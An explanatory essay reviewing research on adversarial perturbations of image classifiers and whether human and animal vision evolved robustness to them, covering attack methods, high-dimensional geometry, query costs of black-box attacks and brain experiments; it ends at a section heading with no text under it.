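# Whether biological vision has evolved defences against adversarial perturbations

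## Adversarial perturbations, and what an evolved defence would be

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimisation, that makes a recognition system give a different answer, usually a wrong one. Researchers know the effect best from artificial neural networks, layered programs that learn to classify images from labelled examples. People mostly see nothing wrong with the same altered images. Natural selection shaped human eyes and brains, but whether it gave them some protection that the networks lack involves three separate questions: whether biological vision is robust to such perturbations, what makes it so if it is, and whether selection against misleading inputs was the cause.

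### Building a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and changed each one so slightly that the two versions looked alike to the eye. AlexNet labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the change averaged 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

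Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let f be the classifier, and let l be the wrong label that the attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r still between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error score for the label l, and adjusted the weighting until they found a small r that made the classifier output l.

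This search takes little computation if the attacker uses the gradient. A network is a chain of differentiable operations, so one backward pass can compute how fast the error score would rise or fall if each pixel value went up a little. Programmers use the same calculation in training to adjust the network's connection weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

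Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search down to a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error score, θ the connection weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓJ the gradient with respect to the image. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error. With ε at about one grey level, this step made a network misclassify a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on a single weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have average size m, the step shifts the sum by ε × m × n. For an image with 150,528 values and an ε of 1/255, the shift is about 590 times the average weight, although no single pixel has changed visibly. They concluded that networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions. Theorists are still looking for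 the explanation, in work that includes *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Later attacks repeat the step many times and pull the perturbation back inside a size limit after each step.

The searches described above are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the target's internal workings. An attacker without that knowledge can rely on transfer, the effect that a perturbation found on one system has on another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six small classifiers of handwritten digits. Perturbations that always fooled their source classifier fooled the others 2% to 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Transfer is also the only way to attack a brain, so experimenters design the perturbation on an artificial network, called the guide model, and then show the result to a person or an animal.

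The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues computed new perturbations against the current network at each training step, and gave the original and perturbed images equal weight. This training lowers the worst-case error within the size limit as well as the ordinary error. On handwritten digits, it reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

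The defence is still partial on photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robustly trained classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They label 71% to 80% of untouched images correctly, but only 42% to 62% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4/255. The training also doesn't make the networks classify images as people do. On images designed to make the networks disagree with one another, each network's choices matched people's only about as often as expected by chance.

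Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake. Their definition does not require the image to look unchanged to a human, as many descriptions do, because that would rule out any adversarial image that works on humans. Nor does it depend on disagreement with human judgement. The paper counts an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people give the original image, on the assumption that a small change does not alter what the picture really shows. This assumption is safe for very small changes and gets weaker as they grow.

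### How small is small

Studies measure the size of a perturbation in different units, which can easily lead to faulty comparisons between brains and networks. Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. The Euclidean length (L2) of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. If every value changes by the same amount a, the length is a × √150,528, or about 388a. The pixel budget is the experimenter's upper limit on this length.

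| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Length (L2) | Average change per value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Barely noticeable to people | 1 | 0.7 |
| Every value by one grey level (1/255) | 1.5 | 1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.1 |
| A common budget for adversarial training | 3 | 2 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Budget below which people were presumed stable | 30 | about 20 |
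| Every value by 32/255 | 48.7 | 32 |

(The averages in the last column are root-mean-square values. The single pixel is of course a visible dot and not a faint haze.)

The first row comes from *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, in which Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked people whether two images shown in quick succession were identical. At length 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure of 30 comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) estimated that random changes up to that length do not change people's answers. Researchers had commonly assumed that the same was true of every change of that length, including optimised ones, and Gaziv and colleagues tested this assumption.

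A perturbation's length is a crude measure of how noticeable it is to people. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that shifting the whole picture slightly produces a large length but hardly any visible difference, whereas a short perturbation that removes an important edge can change what a person sees. According to an analysis by Tramèr and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, an attacker allowed a length above about 20 can change a person's answer without any model of the brain, by pasting in a piece of the target object. So when a perturbation of length near 30 changes a person's answer, it may have exploited a weakness, or the picture may now actually contain something else.

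### Why nobody can attack a brain directly

In primates, recognition begins at the retina, where photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals. They are densest in the fovea, a small pit at the centre, and resolution falls steadily towards the edge of the view. The optic nerve carries the signals through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, where neurons respond to simple local features such as the orientation of a line. Later areas include V4, where neurons respond to more complex shapes and textures. The pathway for recognising objects ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), about six stages in. Guo and colleagues loosely compare IT to the layer of a network just before its final classification, though this leaves out much of how vision works. As Elsayed and colleagues note, the visual cortex has many times more feedback than feedforward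 connections, and the eyes move across a scene in jumps, while a typical image classifier processes one still picture in one forward pass.

Nobody knows all the connections and their strengths in a living visual system, so experimenters cannot compute the gradient that a white-box attack needs and must rely on a guide model instead. If that model resembles the brain poorly, its perturbations will miss weak spots that the brain does have. Guo and colleagues, who recorded from monkeys, therefore call any sensitivity they measure in IT "strictly a lower bound" on what a white-box attack would reveal. The effect they measured for perturbations of length 1, for example, grew 2.7-fold between the second and the sixth day as they refitted the guide model to the recordings.

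For artificial networks, the error is in the opposite direction. Their robustness is usually measured as the share of images they still classify correctly under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat every such figure as an upper bound, because someone may find a stronger attack. But an attacker can use a network's gradient and has no equivalent for a person, so comparing a network under white-box attack with a person under a transferred one makes the person look more robust by comparison. Gaziv and colleagues make the comparison fairer by testing people against a surrogate, a second network of the same type as the guide model but with a different random start, so that neither the people nor the surrogate face an attack built on their own internals.

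Perhaps the nearest approach to white-box access is to attack a computer simulation of an animal's visual system. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, using a model of the fruit fly's motion vision with 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections. The connections follow the fly's real wiring diagram, and training set only 734 free parameters. The researchers added a small classifier that used the activity of the motion-detecting cells to judge whether an approaching object would hit the fly. They then computed gradients back through the classifier and the model to the pattern on the object's surface. The model was robust to noise, flicker, jitter and fog, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers optimised the surface pattern against it.

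They offer this as a hypothesis to test on real flies, which seems appropriate. The hit-or-miss classifier is not part of the fly's wiring, and the surface patterns do not fit on the scale above. Still, a system with biological wiring withstood ordinary disturbances and failed under optimised ones, so withstanding ordinary disturbances is poor evidence of protection against optimised ones.

### Human vision as proof that robustness is possible

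Much of the interest in biological vision comes from an engineering argument: people recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by the perturbations that fool networks, so a system can be both accurate and robust, and engineers should find out how people manage it. Borji makes this argument most openly. In reply to researchers who had proposed that more robust systems must be less accurate, he calls human vision "the existing proof" that both are achievable together. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes a weaker claim, that human vision appears particularly robust to small perturbations, and takes this as a reason to test biological features in networks. Elsayed and colleagues say that if we knew conclusively that the brain resists some class of adversarial images, that would prove a similar mechanism is possible in machines.

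The condition is the weakest part of the argument. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, "or at least" that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. The second claim is much closer to what researchers have observed, which is that perturbations designed on standard networks (those trained only on ordinary images) mostly fail to transfer to humans. The first claim also requires assuming that no other small perturbations would work better on humans. Guo and colleagues, based on their recordings from IT neurons, dispute the general belief that primate vision is the gold standard for robustness. Gaziv and colleagues report that perturbations designed on robustly trained networks do change what people see.

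Even if the condition holds, researchers disagree about whether copying biological vision is a promising approach. In Nautilus' *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology*, the computer scientist Zico Kolter doubts that anyone understands biological vision well enough to build a resistant system from it, and expects more from training on vastly larger amounts of data. In the same article, the computational neuroscientist Benjamin Evans says that evolution has been optimising organisms for millions of years, and that it makes sense to look at its solutions and try to reverse-engineer them.

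Evans's remark adds a claim that the engineering argument does not depend on. Human robustness serves equally well as an existence proof whether it comes from genes, childhood experience or some accident of anatomy.

### What the claim of an evolved defence requires

An evolved defence is a heritable trait that spread because it protected its bearers against the inputs in question. To say that vision evolved a defence against adversarial perturbations is therefore to say three things:

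1. The robustness exists. Small optimised changes to the input fail to mislead the animal, and the reason is not merely that experimenters have searched in the wrong place.
2. It is heritable. Animals get it from their parents through their genes, and do not each acquire it through experience.
3. It spread because of such inputs. Ancestors without the trait were misled by inputs tuned to mislead them, and left fewer offspring as a result.

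Because of the lower-bound problem, no number of failed searches for a reliable small perturbation can prove the first condition, but finding one would count against it.

Adversarial training shows why the second condition needs its own evidence. Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of one network design, ResNet50, that differed only in how much adversarial training they received, if any. Attacks on the robustly trained versions were far less effective, even though all four shared the same design, which is the closest thing a network has to an inheritance. People also have years of visual experience before they are tested, so much of the difference between people and networks may be learned. Kolter's bet on data fits this reading. But animals inherit their capacity to learn, and selection might have favoured a way of learning that happens to produce robust vision. That way of learning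 would then be the trait that has to meet the third condition.

Robustness can also be heritable and still be a by-product of a trait that selection favoured for another reason. The fovea is an example. Elsayed and colleagues observe that a perturbation which depends on fine detail at the edge of an image would have no effect on a person looking at the centre, because the eye cannot resolve that detail there. If resolution falls off towards the edge because sharp vision everywhere would need too much nerve tissue, then people inherit protection against some perturbations as a side effect of saving nerve tissue. Garcia-Duran and colleagues similarly suggest that tight limits on energy may have shaped whatever robustness their fly model shows.

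The third condition concerns how a trait evolved. Photon noise, rain and haze have always troubled eyes, but nothing adjusts them to exploit a particular viewer's weaknesses, so a trait that spread because it helped animals see through rain is a defence against rain rather than against an opponent. A moth whose ancestors survived because birds overlooked their wing pattern is a better candidate for the opponent, since the birds' failures determined which patterns were passed on. Borji writes that our visual system evolved to work with high reliability and without "deadly mistakes", with a few harmless illusions as the trade-off. That is plausible, but it describes selection for reliable vision in general. It would support an evolved defence in the sense used here only if a fair share of the deadly mistakes came from inputs tuned to fool the eye.

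## Why random and natural noise almost never produces them

Photon noise, rain and haze alter the images that reach an eye, and some of these alterations could be harmful by chance. If this happened often, animals would constantly meet adversarial perturbations even if no opponent created them. How often it happens depends largely on geometry, and the simplest case is a classifier with a flat boundary.

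### One direction out of 150,528

An image with d pixel values is a point in a space of d dimensions. A linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary and gives one answer on each side. Suppose the image lies at distance ρ from the boundary. The shortest perturbation that changes the answer has length ρ and points straight at the boundary, in a direction w. Movement at right angles to w doesn't affect the answer, so only a perturbation's component along w matters.

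Now add random noise of length r, with every direction equally likely. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of the noise along d perpendicular axes add up to r². Since no axis is special, each squared component averages r²/d, and the typical (root-mean-square) component along w is

r/√d

For a 224 by 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. Random noise must therefore be about 388 times as long as the worst-case perturbation before its typical component towards the boundary is large enough to reach it. Even then, it crosses only about one time in six, because half the time it points away from the boundary and otherwise it often falls short. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the boundary lies at distance 1, a change people barely notice, the noise needs a length of 388, which changes pixel values on average by the whole range from black to white. *Analysis of classifiers'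 robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) drew early attention to this gap between random and adversarial robustness.

Shorter noise hardly ever succeeds. The chance that the component along w makes up at least a fraction t of the noise's length is at most

exp(−d t²/2)

Researchers had presumed that people's answers are stable under noise of length up to 30. For noise of length 30 and a boundary at distance 1, t = 1/30 and the exponent is −150,528/1,800, or about −83.6, so the chance of crossing the boundary is at most 5 × 10⁻³⁷. By comparison, someone who saw ten new images a second for eighty years would see about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ images. A classifier with 1,000 categories has more boundaries to cross, but even 999 boundaries at distance 1 would raise that upper limit only to 5 × 10⁻³⁴.

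### Curved boundaries

Real networks have curved boundaries, and random noise would hit a boundary more easily if it bent around the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved the boundary can be before the argument fails. They measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. If this radius is large enough compared with the image's distance from the boundary, the factor √d still holds, up to a constant.

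They also examined perturbations that are mostly random and only slightly adversarial. The attacker draws m directions at random and looks for the worst combination of them. The perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times the worst-case length, so an attacker with a random 1% of the directions needs only ten times that length. For four networks, with m between 1% and 100% of d, they measured average lengths within 10% of this prediction. No living opponent controls every pixel of what a viewer sees, but this result suggests that partial control could be enough to fool the viewer.

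The proof is weaker for completely random noise, where m = 1. If the boundary is at distance 1, the ball must have a radius of more than 750,000, while the space of images is only 388 across, so in practice the boundary can have no noticeable bend. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the curvature of real boundaries from two-dimensional slices and found it low enough for the proof to apply when m is about d/1,000. Experiments that measure how often networks fail in random noise give better support for the full factor of 388.

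### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran such experiments, and turned the argument around. They started from a classifier's error rate in noise and worked out how close its nearest error must be. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The noise has a length of about σ√d, but its component along w has standard deviation σ whatever the dimension. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and its boundary is flat, then the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

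ρ = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.33σ. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error lies at 0.23, while the noise itself has a length of about 39 in a 224 by 224 colour image.

A similar result holds for the noisy copies without any assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all regions that contain a given share of the copies, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) leaves the remaining copies farthest away. So if 1% of the copies are errors, at least half of all copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, in any number of dimensions.

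The inequality does not cover the clean image at the centre of this cloud. A boundary could curve around the clean image and leave it farther from any error than most of its noisy copies are. Ford and colleagues therefore checked several networks by gradient search, and mostly found errors at about the distance expected if the boundary were flat. In one case, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network label 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the clean image, and the search found one at 0.189. One exception was a robustly trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

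The inequality implies that a robust observer must make extremely few errors on noisy images. Gaussian noise of length 30 has a σ of about 0.077. If an observer gets only one noisy copy in a million wrong, at least half the copies still lie within 0.37 of an image it gets wrong, well under the barely noticeable length of 1. For a typical copy to be at least 1 away from any such image, the observer's error rate would have to be roughly 10⁻³⁸ or lower.

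People make mistakes more often than that. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note that Ford and colleagues' argument applies to any classifier, human or machine, so people may inevitably have adversarial examples too. They add that these need not be the same as the networks' adversarial examples.

The inequality is hard to apply to people because it requires a fixed set of images that the observer gets wrong. A typical network gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, but a person may not, because attention lapses, the eyes land on a different spot and neurons respond variably. Someone who misjudges 1% of noisy pictures might always fail on the same 1%, in which case the inequality applies. Or they might fail on every picture one time in a hundred. Then no picture is reliably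 misjudged, and the inequality doesn't imply that a small change to a picture would make them misjudge it reliably. We could get a fixed set of errors by counting the state of the brain as part of the input, but the nearest error might then involve a different brain state that no change to the picture would produce.

An experimenter could distinguish these cases by showing people the same noisy pictures repeatedly and checking whether they make the same mistakes. The noise would have to be weak enough to leave the object visible, since Ford and colleagues assume that it does not change the correct answer. Some human mistakes probably recur, so some noisy images likely lie close to images that people misclassify. The distance depends on how often the mistakes recur. For clean images, it also depends on the shape of the boundary between images people classify correctly and those they misclassify,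 which nobody has measured.

### When nearby errors are unavoidable

Other theorists have asked whether any classifier could avoid nearby errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Their network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But when they ran a gradient search along the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were therefore too rare for random sampling to find, but close to a typical point.

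"Adversarial Spheres" proved that if a classifier gets any fixed share of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. The theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors. A network whose design suited the problem better learned to classify every point correctly from 50 million examples, so it had no adversarial examples. When trained on only one million examples, the same design made no mistakes in 20 million tests but still had adversarial examples.

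Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem about images, treated as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. They assume that the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, and that the images of this class are not too concentrated: their probability density is nowhere more than U times that of uniformly random pixels. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of an image that the classifier puts in another class, with a probability of at least

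1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

If U is 1, so that the "class" consists of pure static, this probability is 99.97% at ε = 1. But neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, so photographs occupy a minute part of the cube and U is enormous. Even if a class only confined each pixel value to half its range, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 129, over four times the length of 30 discussed above. The theorem therefore does not rule out a visual system that is robust to small changes in real scenes.

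Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the images, the attacker and the measure of distance. They also show that high dimensionality alone does not make images easy to attack. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's side length. In their experiments, small colour photographs with 3,072 values were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136, which they attribute at least partly to the photographs' greater complexity.

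The theorem in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* makes assumptions about the classifier instead. It covers convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in the image, when their connection weights are random, as they are before training. The network must choose between two answers, have a fixed number of layers that narrow towards the output, and use a smooth response function. For a given image x, a single gradient step changes such a network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. For most images, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image. A uniform mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has a length of about 194, so ‖x‖/√d is 0.5, though the actual step is a multiple of this that depends on the network's design. An earlier proof, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional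 Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), put no limit on the width of the layers but needed longer perturbations.

The theorem suggests that stacking layers of filters does not produce robustness by default, although random networks differ from both trained networks and brains. If biological vision is robust, something else about its structure or learning has to explain why.

Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample this set, they started from images of random static, followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed a threshold, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For a standard ResNet50, they spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while the photographs of a single class spread over about 20. They argue that a set extending in nearly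 every dimension must pass close to any image. In their simplified model, where the set is a k-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space, the squared distance from a random point to the set averages (D − k)/6, plus a correction for the ellipsoid's limited size. Across 18 networks for small photographs, those with higher accuracy under attack had classes with fewer dimensions. The most robust network's classes still had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the photographs.

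The correlation is suggestive, but the sampling method produces part of it. The starting images already spread over every dimension. If a class lies close to them, the search hardly moves them and the samples keep that spread, so a short distance itself raises the measured dimension. The contrast with human vision is also weaker than it appears, because the figure of 20 describes photographs of a class, not all the images that a person would accept as members of it. Nobody can sample that larger set in the same way, because the search needs a gradient and a person can't provide one.

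### How natural noise differs from static

The calculations above assume noise that is equally strong in every direction, like the static on an untuned television. Photon noise is fairly close to this because photons arrive independently at each receptor, although its strength varies with brightness. Other natural disturbances change neighbouring pixels together. Haze mixes the whole scene with a nearly uniform brightness, rain adds streaks, and blur mainly alters edges.

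Static and haze differ in their spectrum, which is how power is divided between coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) and fine detail (high ones). Static has equal power at all frequencies. In natural images, power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, so coarse patterns dominate. Haze fades the scene's own pattern, so the change it makes has much the same spectrum as the scene.

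Correlated noise of this kind is spread over fewer directions, which can greatly change the odds. Suppose noise of length r is spread evenly over k directions. If w is one of them, the typical component along w is r/√k. If w is perpendicular to all of them, the component is zero. With k = 1,000 and a length of 30, the typical component is 0.95, and the noise would cross a boundary at distance 1 about one time in seven. So the probability of 5 × 10⁻³⁷ applies to static, and natural noise could be far more dangerous or harmless, depending on which directions the viewer is sensitive to. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the earlier bounds to correlated noise, noise that hits only a few pixels, and rounding errors.

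Natural disturbances do make networks fail, but usually by changing the image a great deal. Even haze that brightened every pixel value by only 0.1 would have a length of 39. Robustness to one disturbance doesn't always bring robustness to another. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network more accurate on blurred and noisy images but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time and the standard one 85%. Training on Gaussian noise made networks moderately more robust to adversarial perturbations. If brains are similar, coping with photon noise would also make them somewhat more robust to adversarial perturbations, but coping with fog might not.

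The same paper gives an example of a subtle change that caused many errors without being optimised to do so. A network trained with Gaussian noise labelled 57% of very noisy photographs correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, though people can hardly see the difference. It labelled one compressed picture of a space shuttle a "submarine". This fits the isoperimetric argument, since pictures that are already noisy tend to lie close to errors, so a small structured change can be enough to cause one.

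### Hard photographs

Networks also fail on unaltered photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) gave such images their name, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how the ImageNet-A collection of them was built. Its makers gathered photographs that users had uploaded and tagged, ran a ResNet50 on them, and kept only those it misclassified with high confidence. After they removed pictures with several objects, 7,500 photographs in 200 categories remained.

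These photographs are called adversarial because someone chose them for making a network fail. They are not perturbations, because nobody produced them by slightly changing a photograph that the network classified correctly. An unusual viewpoint or a misleading background can make a photograph hard to classify even when no small change to it would correct the error. The collection is therefore evidence that natural scenes can be difficult for a network, but it does not establish whether nature produces adversarial perturbations.

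*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) proposes a narrower definition, under which a natural adversarial image is a misclassified photograph that an imperceptible change would correct. This is closer to a natural counterpart of a perturbation, but for standard networks it is probably too easy to satisfy. If nearly every image lies close to a decision boundary, so do most of the images the network gets wrong, whatever made them hard to classify.

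*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarial errors on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, the ordinary errors lay near the true boundary, on images that people would also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only images that the task might produce, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of those left were near the true boundary.

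Natural scenes are under a similar restriction, because real objects and real light have to produce them. This is another reason to expect few adversarial errors from nature, but it does not rule them out, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors even when their search stayed on the sphere. Kindermans and Staats saw a similar reduction when they trained the network with Gaussian noise and left the attacker unrestricted. Eyes that work in dim light receive roughly this kind of noise throughout life, so a visual system might gain some protection against optimised perturbations just by learning, or evolving, to see in dim light.

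## How much search it takes to find one

Since noise almost never produces an adversarial perturbation, an opponent has to search for one. A species can search only through selection, in which the variants that mislead a predator or rival more often leave more offspring. Selection doesn't compute a gradient through the predator's brain. Engineers have a similar problem in a black-box attack, where they have no access to the network's internal workings. They submit an altered image, look at the answer, and alter the image again. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries gives a rough idea of how much trial and error it takes to find a perturbation.

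### Estimating a gradient from answers alone

Many classifiers return a confidence score for each category as well as a label. An attacker can use the scores to measure the slope for each pixel value by raising that value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the results, which takes two queries per value. According to *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a single gradient step takes 536,406 queries on Inception-v3, an image classifier whose input has 299 × 299 × 3 values. A white-box attacker gets the same information from one backward pass.

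ZOO, an attack from 2017, changes the image after each slope measurement instead of measuring the whole gradient first. Each step takes two queries, but the attack needs a great many steps. Alzantot and colleagues tried it on 100 ImageNet photographs, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each. ZOO reached the target for 18% of the photographs, and its successful attacks took a median of 2.6 million queries.

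An attacker who measures slopes along random directions instead of single pixels still needs a number of queries proportional to the number of dimensions to keep the perturbation to a given length. An attacker who measures only m of the d directions can move only along those, so by the rule of Fawzi and colleagues the perturbation must be √(d/m) times as long. For a 224 by 224 colour image, measuring 1% of the directions takes about 3,000 queries and makes the perturbation ten times as long. An attacker can therefore save queries by accepting a more visible perturbation.

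### Evolving a perturbation

GenAttack uses an evolutionary search instead of estimating slopes. It starts with a few copies of the image, each with different random noise, and ranks them by the network's score for the target label relative to all the others. The best copy passes unchanged into the next generation. The rest of that generation are offspring of two parents, and better-ranked copies are more likely to become parents. Each offspring takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, then undergoes random mutations. The program trims any change above the size limit, which was 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13 grey levels.

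On the same task as ZOO, GenAttack reached the target every time, with a median of 11,081 queries. Alzantot and colleagues recommend six candidates per generation, which makes this about 1,850 generations. They found that larger populations need fewer generations but more queries in total. This trade-off matters for the comparison with nature because a species can test many individuals at once.

The search is much shorter if any wrong answer will do. In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022), Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper evolved perturbations of up to 6/255 per pixel value against three standard ImageNet networks. The median number of queries was 77, 211 and 276 for the three networks, and nearly every attack succeeded. Against a robustly trained network, the median was 1,187 queries, and the attack still succeeded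 on 93.5% of the images.

Evolutionary search also gets past some defences that stop gradient attacks. In gradient masking, a defence makes a model look robust by hindering the attacker's search, but harmful perturbations still exist. For example, rounding pixel values to a few levels flattens the slopes that ZOO estimates. Alzantot and colleagues tested this defence on ImageNet and found that ZOO succeeded 8% of the time, while GenAttack, which uses evolutionary search, succeeded 95% of the time. If a brain were robust only because its gradients were hard to measure, this would hinder an experimenter more than a species evolving to fool it.

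### Answers without scores

A predator reveals only whether it attacks, not how confident it is in that choice. The closest engineering counterpart is an adversarial attack that uses only a model's final label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that such attacks are hard because the label usually changes only near a decision boundary, so queries elsewhere give little information about which direction to search.

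Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got around this with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random static. The attack takes a random step sideways, then a small step towards the original photograph, and keeps the new image only if the network still misclassifies it. It adjusts the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed. Against a ResNet50, the median perturbation shrank to a length of about 0.12, an eighth of what people can barely notice. The best gradient attack in the comparison reached 0.11.

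An attacker who sees only a model's labels can find very small perturbations, but the search is long. Alzantot and colleagues estimate that the Boundary Attack needs about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack, which would put it at roughly 800,000.

Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests its attack with limits of 500 to 5,000. Such attacks need fewer queries partly because the attacker has an example of the target class. On ImageNet, moving a photograph in a direction derived from an image of the target class made it reach that class 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a direction derived from an image of some other class. Natural selection has no such example. It has to start from what the ancestors looked like, and each intermediate form has to survive, so these query counts probably understate how much search a species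 would need.

### Searching a smaller space

If the number of queries grows with the number of dimensions, an attacker can use fewer queries by searching fewer dimensions. GenAttack does this by evolving the noise on a coarse grid and stretching it to the size of the photograph. Removing both the coarse grid and a rule that reduces mutation when progress stalls raised the median number of queries from 11,081 to 97,493.

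An attack that changes a single pixel searches an even smaller space, with two numbers for the position and three for the colour. But Lapid and colleagues note that this attack, which also uses an evolutionary algorithm, sometimes needed thousands of queries. So even a small space can take many queries to search if few of its patterns work.

Their own choice of starting pattern shortens the search considerably. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which randomly raises or lowers each colour by the full amount allowed. A 224 by 224 image then has only 672 free choices instead of 150,528. With a limit of 18/255 per pixel value, a length of about 27, the first random set of stripes was usually enough to fool a ResNet50 (the median was one query), because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns.

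Reznik and colleagues made the images that robustly trained networks classify differently by restricting their search to the inputs of BigGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures of objects. Each candidate had 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled the details of the picture and two set the mix of two object categories. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES drew 22 candidates per generation from a bell-shaped distribution, then moved and reshaped the distribution based on which candidates scored best. A candidate scored well if one classifier confidently assigned it to the first category and the other confidently assigned it to the second.

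Each run lasted at most 500 generations, or 11,000 images. Reznik and colleagues made eight runs for each combination of classifiers and categories, testing up to 88,000 images, and kept the best three. Their search was easier than a search for an adversarial perturbation because the images did not have to be small changes to a photograph.

They point out that targeting an individual human observer in this way is difficult. In their own experiment, participants judged 203 images in about 20 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 18 hours to judge 11,000 images, and more than 4,000 hours to answer ZOO's 2.6 million queries. A search of BigGAN's inputs guided by one person's answers therefore looks possible but laborious. It might need extra repeats, because human answers vary more than a network's.

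### Images evolved by living neurons

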